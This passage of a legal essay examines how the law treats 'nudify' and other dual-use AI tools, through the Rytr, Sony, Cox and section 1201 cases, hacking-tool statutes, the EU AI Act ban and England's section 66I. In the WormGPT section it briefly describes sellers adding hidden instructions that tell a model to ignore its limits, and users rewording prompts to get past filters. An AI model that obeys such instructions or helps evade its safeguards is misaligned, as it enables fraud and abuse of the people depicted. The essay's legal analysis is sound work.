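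Huddleston's conviction supports a marketing test less than it appears to. He pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether selling on a hacking forum while repeatedly warning against crime proves a criminal purpose. Prosecutors also had evidence about a second product, Net Seal, which he had used to help another man distribute malware to 3,000 people. Even so, his choice of forum was reasonable evidence of his purpose. A seller can predict who will buy on HackForums, much as the laughing-gas sellers in *Travia* could predict who would buy balloons outside a concert. A photo editor's provider who bought advertising on a board for sexual deepfakes would find that choice similarly hard to explain.

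### Rytr and a feature inside a general AI tool

The case whose product was closest to a general AI model concerned fake reviews. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts and story plots. The FTC's 2024 *Complaint* objected to one of them, "Testimonial & Review", which Rytr had offered since April 2021. The user picked a tone and typed a few words, and the software wrote up to three reviews. One user who entered "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a glowing review, written as if by a dog owner, which said the dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. The user had supplied none of those details.

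The FTC's best evidence came from Rytr's own records, which showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 in December 2022, more than 1,200 a day, for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and no customer has that many real experiences to review. The agency did not give the total number of subscribers, so it is unclear how typical these users were.

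The FTC made two claims. The first was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory that holds a business responsible for giving others the means to deceive the public. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool, which deceived the shops' customers but not the shops themselves. The second claim was unfairness, which requires a likely and substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. To support this claim, the FTC alleged that the review feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

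Rytr settled, and the FTC's final order of December 2024 bars it from offering any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews. Consumer groups supported the action. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that the service's design made misleading reviews by far its most likely use, and Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that users did not have to enter anything about their experience of a product.

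Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since someone could use any of them to write a fake review. He accepted that the FTC could act against products with no reasonable lawful use, such as punch boards made for illegal shop lotteries. For a product with lawful uses, he thought the agency had to prove that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the particular customer would use it to break the law. In a 1963 case, for example, a clockmaker was liable because it did nothing despite knowing that a company it had licensed to use its trademark was deceiving buyers.

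*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) focused on the evidence of harm, noting that the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted. Holyoak thought that even an inaccurate draft could help an honest reviewer. For example, a dog owner reviewing a shampoo might read a draft that mentioned shedding, remember that the shampoo had made it worse, and say so. She also asked why Rytr would offer three drafts for comparison if it expected users to post them unread. SIIA, a software industry association, shared the dissenters' wider concern and warned in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that the case could have a chilling effect on the whole AI industry.

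The dissenters later prevailed. In December 2025, the date given in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the commission set the settlement aside by two votes to none. Ferguson was by then its chairman. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the means-and-instrumentalities theory may apply:

- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material;
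- a product is inherently deceptive;
- a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break consumer protection law.

The commissioners found that the facts alleged against Rytr fitted none of these. Rytr had made no deceptive marketing material, its tool could produce an editable first draft of an honest review, and the original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew what users did with their drafts. The commissioners also rejected the unfairness claim for lack of evidence of injury, and cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

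The dissenters had the better argument about the complaint as the FTC wrote it. An agency that alleges a product has almost no lawful use should be able to show at least one unlawful use. But their comparison with pencils is too generous to Rytr. Rytr had a record of a customer producing 39,200 reviews of counterfeit goods in a month, which a pencil maker would not have, and Holyoak acknowledged that the high-volume drafts seemed likely to have been fake if anyone used them. A narrower case, based on what Rytr knew about its heaviest users, might have satisfied Ferguson's test. No court ruled on either version of the case, so the law remains unsettled and the episode shows only how two sets of commissioners read it.

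Two features of the case matter for image models. The FTC quoted no advertisement in which Rytr invited anyone to post fake reviews, so it had to argue that the review feature was useless for anything lawful, which is much harder to prove. The outcome also depended on what counted as the product. Rytr as a whole was plainly a general writing tool, but the majority judged the review feature by itself. The same choice would arise if a general photo editor had a button labelled "remove clothes". Judging the editor as a whole would let the provider hide a purpose-built tool among harmless ones.

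### How sellers avoid the test

The simplest way to avoid a ban that relies on marketing is to reword the sales pitch. The FTC's order against Rytr defined the banned service largely by how Rytr presented it, so a service marketed as a general writing assistant would arguably have complied even if it wrote reviews on request.

A seller who rewords its marketing, however, must still let customers who want an abusive tool recognise it. It can do this through affiliates or private chat groups, which are harder for an investigator to find than a home page. But the agent who approached Fleming obtained the banners just by asking for them, and commission payments can show that a seller paid for advertising it claims not to control. Chat groups are riskier for prosecutors to rely on, because they need a member, an informer or a warrant to read the messages.

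Users sometimes advertise a product for harmful uses, as in the forum posts that ISD found recommending ordinary photo editors for undressing people. The editors' providers paid nothing for these posts and may not have known about them. Under Grokster, even a provider that knew of such posts would not be liable merely for continuing to sell its product. That seems right, since anyone could otherwise ruin a competitor by recommending its product for abuse. But it also lets a provider profit from a reputation it did nothing to create, as long as its staff never encourage the abuse.

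### What logs and internal messages can prove

Usage logs can help fill this gap if the provider runs the model on its own servers. They can show how many requests asked for nudity, whether the same accounts kept sending them, and whether those accounts paid. Under the test Ferguson described, logs that gave a provider reason to know what a particular customer was doing could be enough to make it responsible for continuing to serve that customer. But in copyright law the logs would show only knowledge, and the claimant would still need evidence of encouragement.

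Internal messages can also be evidence of a harmful purpose. Suppose the provider of a general image editor notices that a tenth of requests are attempts to undress people. If a manager responds by suggesting a filter, the exchange helps the defence. If the manager instead proposes advertising on the forum those users come from, the proposal is evidence of inducement even if the company never buys the advertisements. StreamCast's draft advertisements counted against it whether or not it had released them.

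Logs of generated images should be more persuasive evidence than Rytr's logs. A draft review deceives nobody until someone posts it, and the FTC could not show that anyone had. Where the law prohibits creating a non-consensual intimate image, the harm is complete once the software produces the picture. Investigators would still have to identify at least some of the victims, because the logs would not show whether the person in the photograph had consented.

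Both kinds of evidence have practical limits. A provider may delete its logs quickly, sometimes for good privacy reasons. Investigators also need legal powers to obtain private records, and public advertising often justifies using them. In the pcTattletale case, agents got a warrant for Fleming's emails in July 2022, after he had sent them the banners. A seller who advertises discreetly may never attract enough attention to prompt such an investigation.

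### Applying the test to the five systems

System A, the undressing website, is the easiest case. Its home page advertises the harmful use, and its affiliates, search keywords and support emails will usually confirm that purpose. If the operator rewrites the home page, archived copies and payments to affiliates remain as evidence. An offence like the second part of section 2512 would work particularly well against A, because prosecutors would not have to prove anything about the model behind the site.

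B, the general editor with tested safeguards, should pass. Its advertising is about ordinary editing, and its safeguards contradict any suggestion that its developer wants abusive customers. B could still lose that protection if its marketing team paid influencers to demonstrate a way round the filter, because the filter would then start to look like a pretence.

C has the same advertising as B but no safeguards. Under Grokster, the lack of safeguards cannot establish liability by itself, so C passes a marketing test, however many people it harms, unless other evidence shows that its provider courted abusive users. Search advertising might supply that evidence. A provider that bids on the phrase "undress photo" has chosen its customers as deliberately as Grokster did when it put "Napster" in its website codes.

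The developer's announcements and documentation for D, the open-weight general model, usually describe general image generation. Other people may promote D for sexual images, but the developer didn't make those statements. The developer also won't have usage logs, since people run the model on their own computers. A marketing test would cover D's developer only if it promoted the abusive use itself, for instance by choosing sexual images of real people as sample pictures.

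The marketing for E, the adapter for sexual images of one person, is the name, tags and sample images on its upload page. A page that names an actress and shows her naked would be strong evidence of a harmful purpose. But judging by the tags on Civitai, few uploaders are so open, and one who wants to hide the purpose can give the file a neutral name and explain its use in a private chat. The pictures used to train such a file would be better evidence than anything the uploader wrote.

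## Primary design and the share of lawful uses

A seller can easily rewrite an advertisement, but it is harder to disguise what a product does or what most customers use it for. Some laws therefore prohibit a product if its maker built it mainly for the harmful use, or if it has too little lawful use to be worth protecting. Legislators often put both tests into one statute, although the same software can be prohibited under one and allowed under the other.

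### Video recorders and substantial lawful use

In the 1970s, film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because customers used it to copy films and programmes from television. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the studios by five votes to four in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the justices had first voted five to four for the studios, but one of them changed her mind.

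The majority borrowed its rule from patent law. Under the patent statute, a supplier is liable for knowingly selling a component "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement, but not for selling an ordinary article with a substantial lawful use. The majority applied the same idea to copying equipment, holding that selling it is not contributory infringement (helping somebody else to infringe) if the product is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Ochoa points out that the majority worded this test in three ways in three consecutive sentences, beginning with a product "widely used" for legitimate purposes and ending with one "capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses". The first version depends on what customers do, while the last could protect a product that hardly anybody yet uses lawfully.

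The Betamax had two lawful uses, both forms of recording a programme to watch later. The first was recording with the copyright owner's permission, which some owners gave, including the four big American sports leagues. The second was recording at home without permission, which the majority held was fair use.

The justices have never agreed on how large the lawful share must be. In Grokster (U.S. Supreme Court, 2005), Justice Stephen Breyer noted that nearly 10% of the files on Grokster's network were apparently lawful, close to the roughly 9% of Betamax recording that copyright owners had authorised. He and two colleagues thought this was enough. Three justices thought the evidence of lawful use was too thin, and the other three left the question open. Breyer's comparison favoured Grokster, because the 9% excluded the unauthorised home recording that the Sony majority had also held to be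 lawful.

Sony also had no contact with its customers after the sale, so it could not have stopped them from making any particular copy. The developer of D, the open-weight general model, is in much the same position once people have downloaded the weights. The providers of B and C, the general editors, handle every request, so they can stop particular uses.

### Cox and the two remaining routes to liability

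The Supreme Court applied Sony's rule to a continuing service in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox sells internet access. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing pirated music. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings and could end with disconnection. In those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

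All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. Under his opinion, a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways, and neither applied to Cox. The first is inducement, the rule from Grokster, which requires that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. The second is to show that the provider sold a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

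The word "only" mattered because, for more than 50 years, appeals courts had also imposed liability on anyone who knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept a version of that rule based on aiding and abetting. She still sided with Cox, because a notice identified an internet connection and not the person using it, who could have been anyone in a household or a hospital. But she thought the majority's rule went too far. She wrote, in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, that an access provider would escape liability even if it knowingly served a company whose website "exclusively hosts illegally obtained copyrighted material". A rule like the majority's would also protect a firm that rents computers to A, the undressing website, because renting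 out computers is about as general a service as providing internet access.

Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not tell which buyers would infringe, but a service provider may learn that a particular customer is infringing and must then decide whether to keep serving them. This objection is stronger for image generators than it was for Cox, because an access provider sees an account and some traffic, while the provider of C receives the photograph and the instruction to undress the person in it.

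Cox binds courts only in copyright cases. It does not limit what legislators may prohibit and does not govern claims over intimate images. Even trademark law, which is closely related to copyright, has a broader test, under which a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa expects trademark defendants to use Cox to challenge that test. Judges in a nudify case might find Cox's reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

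### AI tools after Cox

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) concludes that an AI provider should not be liable merely because some users generate infringing material, as long as the tool has substantial lawful uses and the provider does not steer it towards infringement. Claimants seem to have read the decision the same way. After Cox, The New York Times and other news publishers gave up their theory that OpenAI materially contributed to infringement by its users, and the judge permanently dismissed it in August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

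Inducement claims have had more success. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese company MiniMax over Hailuo, an image and video generator that it sold as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and advertised with pictures of the studios' characters. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the judge refused to dismiss the case because this advertising could amount to inducement. Midjourney, another image generator, argued in August 2026 that the studios suing it had no comparable evidence. According to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026), its reply brief attributed much of the evidence they cited to third parties.

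*Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, from May 2026, is the most useful early ruling for design tests. Authors who sued NVIDIA alleged that its toolkit for building language models included scripts (small automated programs) that downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA replied that the toolkit was a general product, like Cox's internet service. But the authors had challenged only the scripts, and the judge accepted that these, as the authors described them, might have no lawful use. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) stresses that this was a preliminary ruling, in which a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. If the approach survives, courts would judge a photo editor's "remove clothes" button by the button's own lawful uses, as the FTC's majority judged Rytr's review feature.

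### Three ways to break the ban on circumvention tools

Congress had already written a design test that covers parts of products. Since 1998, American copyright law has prohibited trade in tools for getting past the digital locks on films, games and other works. Section 1201(a)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17* applies to any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" that meets one of three conditions:

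- its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent a lock;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention;
- the seller, or someone working with the seller's knowledge, markets it for circumvention.

One condition is enough, so the law prohibits a tool with the wrong design however carefully it is marketed, as well as an innocently designed tool that its seller promotes for the wrong use. No one has to prove that a customer pirated anything. The appeals court explained, in the opinion that Seltzer reproduces on her course page, that Congress wanted to stop piracy before anyone had copied the work.

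*Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000) established the first condition in a dispute over DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The defendants said that its developers had wanted to play their own discs on computers running Linux, for which no licensed player existed. The judge held that this motive did not matter, because the developers had designed DeCSS to decrypt DVDs and had therefore designed it primarily for circumvention.

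An appeals court relied on the second condition in *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005). Volunteers had written a free substitute for Battle.net, Blizzard's official service for playing its games online. Battle.net checked that each player had a valid copy of the game, but the substitute did not. The court found that the substitute had little commercial purpose beyond avoiding Battle.net's restrictions, even though some of its users had bought their games and just wanted a better service.

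Courts seldom have to rely on marketing alone, because a product advertised for circumvention usually does little else. 321 Studios openly promoted its software as a way to copy DVDs, but the federal judge who stopped the sales in 2004 could also point to a part of the program that existed only to defeat the encryption. When the company argued that many customers were making lawful backups, she replied that later lawful use of the copy was no defence for the seller of the tool.

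Her answer shows that the share of lawful uses depends on how the law defines the harmful act. Section 1201 defines it as circumvention, so a customer who breaks a lock for a good reason still counts towards the harmful use. If a nudify law defined the harmful act as generating a nude image of a real person, A's operator would have no lawful use to cite. If the law prohibited only images made without consent, the operator could cite adults who undress pictures of themselves, and someone would have to estimate how many there were.

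### Voice and likeness tools

Tennessee used similar wording in the ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, which protects people against imitations of their voice and likeness. Besides people who publish an imitation, it covers anyone who supplies software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The remedy is a civil action, so a singer could sue the supplier of a tool built to clone her voice. A general speech generator should fall outside the Act even if some customers use it to clone singers. "Purpose or function" is slightly broader than "primarily designed", because a court could look at what the tool mainly does without deciding what its maker intended.

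The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2025, and the new version also applies to tools. This version follows section 1201 closely, covering products primarily designed to make unauthorised digital replicas or that have only limited commercially significant use apart from making them. The bill will lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it.

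Both texts would cover many nudify tools, since a fake nude of a real person is also an unauthorised likeness. But both legislatures were responding largely to musicians and actors, and less to concern about sexual images. These performers can earn money by licensing their voices and faces, and they usually give consent by contract.

### Hacking tools

Hacking tools are the closest software precedent. A security consultant and a criminal may use the same password cracker, and the consultant needs all the same functions. Legislators have been trying to distinguish the two uses for about 25 years.

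Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires members to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer offences, if the person also intends someone to use it for such an offence. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the negotiators chose "primarily" as a compromise. They rejected covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, because they expected prosecutors to find this almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every program and relying on intent alone, which would have left lawful tools without any protection based on their design. They expected "primarily" to exclude most dual-use tools.

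Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 went further by having no design requirement. It is an offence to supply any article, including a program, either intending that someone will use it for a computer misuse offence or "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. Security researchers objected that this could criminalise people who publish ordinary testing tools.

Their worry depends on what "likely" refers to. Suppose one download in 1,000 of a testing program leads to a crime. Any particular copy is then very unlikely to be misused, and the program's author can honestly believe so. After 10,000 downloads, however, somebody has almost certainly misused the program. The offence therefore doesn't cover general tools if "likely" refers to each copy, but it puts D and nearly every popular tool at risk if "likely" refers to the program as a whole.

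The Crown Prosecution Service has dealt with the problem by telling prosecutors, in its guidance, to consider whether the developer made the article deliberately and solely for computer misuse, whether it is on sale commercially through legitimate channels, whether it is widely used for lawful purposes, and how many installations it has. The guidance brings back the design and use tests that Parliament left out. This protects developers in practice, but guidance is easier to change than a statute and does not bind a jury.

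Germany's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in May 2009. A German offence introduced in 2007 covers preparing a computer crime by making or supplying a program whose purpose is to commit one. A security entrepreneur, a university teacher and a computer user complained that the offence exposed them to prosecution for their normal work. The court rejected the complaints as inadmissible because it thought the offence did not apply to them. A program is not covered merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Its developer must have written or altered it with criminal use in mind, and that intention must be evident from the program itself or from how the developer sells and advertises it.

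The German approach gives developers of general tools the clearest protection. It still allows marketing as evidence of design, which is sensible because a program's code often does not show why it was written.

### Chatbots sold for crime

WormGPT shows why a design test for AI can't be based on the model alone. It appeared on a hacking forum in 2023 as a chatbot for criminals. According to the security firm SlashNext, WormGPT's developer claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an open-weight language model from 2021, and to have trained it further on data about malware. SlashNext asked it for an email pressuring an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, and found the result persuasive. The developer later told the journalist Brian Krebs that he had blocked some subjects, including ransomware. The service closed in August 2023.

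A rule that protects any product capable of substantial lawful use might well have protected WormGPT, which was still a language model and could presumably have drafted a covering letter or explained a recipe. Almost any system built on a general model keeps some of this ability, so the "capable" version of the Sony test is too easy for AI systems to satisfy.

The hacking-tool laws would handle WormGPT better. Its developer's extra training and choice of forum are evidence that he adapted GPT-J primarily for crime, which is the question under the Budapest Convention, and the same evidence would be relevant under the German court's test. In the UK, prosecutors could try to prove that he believed customers were likely to use WormGPT for hacking. Section 3A covers only computer misuse, so for the fraudulent emails they would need another offence, such as the Fraud Act 2006's ban on supplying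 articles for fraud. None of this would make GPT-J a criminal tool or its developers responsible for WormGPT.

Some later products took even less work to build. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the WormGPT name and concluded that they ran on Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Their sellers had apparently added hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its usual limits. Apart from those few paragraphs of text, the sellers needed only an account and a price list, so an investigator who compared the weights with the originals might find no difference.

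### Share and total

A test based on the share of lawful use also fails to account for scale. Suppose a nudify site makes 100,000 images, 95% of them abusive, and a general editor makes 200 million, 0.1% of them abusive. The site has made 95,000 abusive images and the editor 200,000. These figures are invented, but the difference in size is realistic.

| | Images made | Abusive share | Abusive images | Lawful images |
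|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify site | 100,000 | 95% | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| General editor | 200,000,000 | 0.1% | 200,000 | 199,800,000 |

A test based on the share of lawful uses would prohibit the site and allow the editor, although the editor produces more than twice as many abusive images. A test based on the total number of abusive images would prohibit the editor and allow the site if the limit were 100,000. Whatever the limit, a test based on the total would eventually prohibit any product that became popular enough.

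The share is nevertheless the right figure for deciding whether to close a product down. Let s be the abusive share, N the number of images, h the average harm of an abusive image and b the average benefit of a lawful one. Closing the product prevents harm of sNh and loses benefits of (1 − s)Nb, so it is worthwhile if

s / (1 − s) > b / h

N cancels out, so the product's size makes no difference. For the site, the left-hand side is 19, so closing the site is worthwhile unless a lawful image does at least 19 times as much good as an abusive image does harm. For the editor, it is 1/999, so closing the editor is worthwhile only if an abusive image does more harm than 999 ordinary edits do good. Some people would still close it, given how trivial most edits are. The calculation also assumes that users do not move to another product. If they did, closing either product would prevent less harm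 and lose less benefit.

The total amount of abuse matters when a measure short of closure could reduce it. If a filter stopped half of the abuse on the editor, it would prevent 100,000 abusive images, more than closing the site would. The cost of developing a filter is largely fixed, so the case for one gets stronger as the product grows. But a share test can only ban or allow a product, and the editor has already passed, so the test gives its provider no reason to build the filter.

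Sellers can also manipulate the share. If the nudify site added a free clothes-changing feature that made two million harmless images, its abusive share would fall from 95% to about 4.5%, even if it made just as many abusive images as before. Judging each function separately, as section 1201 allows, would prevent this. It would also let a court ban a "remove clothes" button in the editor if 150,000 of the button's 160,000 images were abusive (about 94%), while leaving the rest of the editor alone.

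### How the five systems fare

A fails almost every version of the test because its maker built it to undress people in images and it has little other use. The best argument for it is that some customers consent, but whether that argument works depends on how the law defines the harmful act. E, the adapter for sexual images of one person, also fails unless that person agreed to it.

D clearly passes under Sony, section 1201 and the Budapest Convention. It is in doubt only under the broader reading of the UK's "likely to be used" wording. A share test would be almost impossible to apply to D anyway, because there are no usage logs.

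B and C both pass, which is the main objection to relying on design alone. They have the same lawful uses, but C's share of abusive uses could be several times B's and still be a fraction of one per cent. Section 1201 shows that legislators can treat such products differently. It generally does not require makers of electronics or computers to build in a response to any particular digital lock, but Congress made an exception for video recorders, the product whose maker had won in Sony. Starting 18 months after the law's enactment, any new VHS recorder sold in the United States had to comply with a specified copy-control technology.

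## Bans that reach general systems without adequate safeguards

Congress told the makers of VHS recorders which copy-control technology to fit. The EU and UK laws of 2026 also take account of safeguards in general products, but they leave providers to work out which safeguards are enough. Each law has both a test of purpose and a test for missing safeguards. The EU can therefore ban a system even if its provider never intended or advertised the harmful use. This lets regulators treat System C, the general editor without safeguards, differently from System B, the same editor with them.

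### Two routes to an EU ban

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the short title of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices that the EU forbids outright. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, and it has no exception for consent.

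Taken alone, these two points might ban any model capable of producing the material. Article 5(1a) narrows them. A provider may not release a system if producing the material is its intended purpose. If the system has some other purpose, releasing it is still unlawful when both of these conditions hold:

- the prohibited output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get "without requiring significant technical modification";
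- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

To decide what was foreseeable, an authority looks at the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions. This goes well beyond the Act's definition of intended purpose, which relies on what the provider has written or said. An image editor that accepts a photograph of a person, follows typed instructions and was trained on pictures that included nudity will foreseeably produce nude images of people if nothing stops it. The word "reproducible" presumably protects a provider whose system once produced a nude image that nobody can get it to produce again.

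The phrase about significant technical modification distinguishes what a user can do by prompting a model from what an engineer can do by changing it. Retraining the model on pornography plainly modifies it, while rewording a refused request does not. Loading a ready-made adapter falls somewhere between the two, and it is unclear whether the phrase covers it because lawmakers did not define "significant".

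Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reads the ban as covering general image generators and chatbots as well as nudify tools, but says that for these products the EU forbids only the part that generates the material. On that reading, a chatbot company with a poor filter could comply by switching off edits to photographs of people, without withdrawing the chatbot.

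Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, limits the material the ban covers. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover cartoons, or a realistic picture that strips a woman down to a bikini, even if she objects. It also excludes edits that do not increase exposure, such as changing the background of an existing nude photograph. A clothes try-on app is lawful if it never exposes intimate parts, or if the person shown has explicitly agreed to the exposure.

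Deployers have a narrower duty than providers and break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses C to retouch holiday photographs complies even if C accidentally produces a nude image, although C's provider should have added safeguards. An agency that words its prompts to get past B's filter and undress a person in a photograph breaks the rule, although B is lawful.

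### From a simplification bill to a new prohibition

The Commission proposed the bill in November 2025 to simplify the EU's AI rules and postpone some of them. Spain then suggested using it to add a prohibition. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document from early March, shows how other governments reacted. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the bill. Finland opposed adding any prohibited practices, because negotiating them could push adoption close to August 2026 and leave companies with too little notice. Slovenia backed Spain but warned against duplicating existing EU law.

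Ireland wanted to prohibit systems that "enable the generation" of CSAM and non-consensual intimate content, and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. That caution was sensible, because a ban on systems that "enable" such content would have covered any system capable of producing it, including general models.

The European Parliament offered a way around this problem later that month. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement, members voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a ban on "nudifier" systems that would not apply to systems with "effective safety measures" against such images. This exception would protect systems with good filters, but it leaves open how effective a filter must be. Under a strict reading, B's provider could have faced a ban whenever a determined user got past its filter.

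In the final text, lawmakers replaced "effective" with "reasonable and adequate" and added the conditions about foreseeable and reproducible output. They also made good safeguards count only for systems with a purpose other than the banned one. The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the Regulation is dated 8 July. Providers then had a little under five months to comply.

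### What "adequate" means

Recital 12 gives examples of measures that a provider could use, though a provider need not adopt all of them. They include data cleaning, refusal training and filters. A provider can also restrict what customers may do, look for accounts that show signs of abuse, and run a "notice and action" procedure through which a victim can report an image and get a response.

Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of prohibited output. Providers must account for known misuse and for workarounds that a user could foreseeably find without significant technical modification. A provider cannot defend a poor filter just by showing that its rivals' filters are equally poor. Because the safeguards must work "demonstrably",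 a provider that has never tested its filter would struggle to call it adequate, even if it works.

Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, but the recital explaining it asks only for safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a strict regulator could insist on reliable prevention. The difference in wording leaves room for a serious dispute, but the lenient reading seems more likely to succeed, since no filter prevents everything and lawmakers evidently meant to allow some general systems.

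Providers remain responsible after release. If people report a way around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its system and distribution method. A provider that ignored a widely shared trick for beating its filter would lose its protection, however good the filter was at release.

### Who enforces the EU ban, and the maximum fine

National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor, divide the work partly according to who made the model. The AI Office generally has exclusive authority when the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. A national authority would therefore usually handle an undressing website that runs on somebody else's open model. In Germany, that authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which according to Koever has received more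 than 40 new posts for its duties.

Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the higher figure normally applies, but the lower one applies to small and medium-sized enterprises. A provider with €1 billion in turnover could pay up to €70 million. An undressing website with €2 million in turnover could pay at most €140,000 if it qualifies as a small enterprise. That cap makes sense for an honest start-up with a weak filter, but it looks low for a business that exists to sell abuse. An order to stop trading would matter more to such a business.

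The European Commission published draft guidelines on how the new bans work on the day the bans took effect, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore had to judge their own safeguards before they had even a draft. The original prohibitions also took effect before the Commission issued guidelines on them, which it did two days later, on 4 February 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

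The new draft will complement the European Commission's earlier *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. The Commission's page for those guidelines describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. If the new guidelines have the same status, a provider that follows them will have a good argument that it has complied, but no guarantee that a court will agree. The Commission notes that individuals and organisations can go directly to court over a breach, so a judge may have to interpret "adequate" before any regulator does.

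### Section 66I in England and Wales

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* placed its offence in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66I, in force since 29 June 2026. The defendant must have made or supplied a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", meaning a thing for creating such images or "facilitating" their creation. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so the offence can cover a website or a downloadable file as well as an app.

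The court asks whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the defendant supplied the thing for that use, so prosecutors do not have to prove what the supplier wanted. The Duluth jury received a similar instruction about synthetic marijuana. Relevant evidence includes the product's advertising, functions and price list, and the forum where the seller announced it.

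Consent appears only in the defence, not in the offence. The defence requires the accused to prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the generator to create intimate images without the consent of the person shown. Someone who sells adults a tool for undressing pictures of themselves has therefore, on the face of it, supplied a generator, and escapes conviction only by proving that they did everything reasonable to prevent its use on other people's photographs.

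Prosecutors must prove the supply and its apparent purpose beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused must then prove that they took reasonable steps. English courts normally require the accused to show only that this is more likely than not, and they may require less. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, most of the judges in what was then the highest court thought that a comparable provision should require the defendant only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, after which prosecutors would have to disprove it. Courts might or might not treat section 66I the same way. A provider knows what it tested and when, which is a fair argument for making it carry the burden of proof.

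The three-year maximum applies in the Crown Court, while a magistrates' court can impose a fine, a shorter prison term or both. Anyone sentenced to 12 months or more is also subject to the notification rules for sex offenders. The offence also covers acts committed abroad by UK nationals and UK companies.

### The two laws side by side

| Element | EU AI Act, Article 5 | England and Wales, section 66I |
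|---|---|---|
| Type of law | Regulatory ban | Criminal offence |
| In effect since | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Conduct | Releasing or using a system | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing |
| Product | An AI system | Any thing, including a program, a file or a service |
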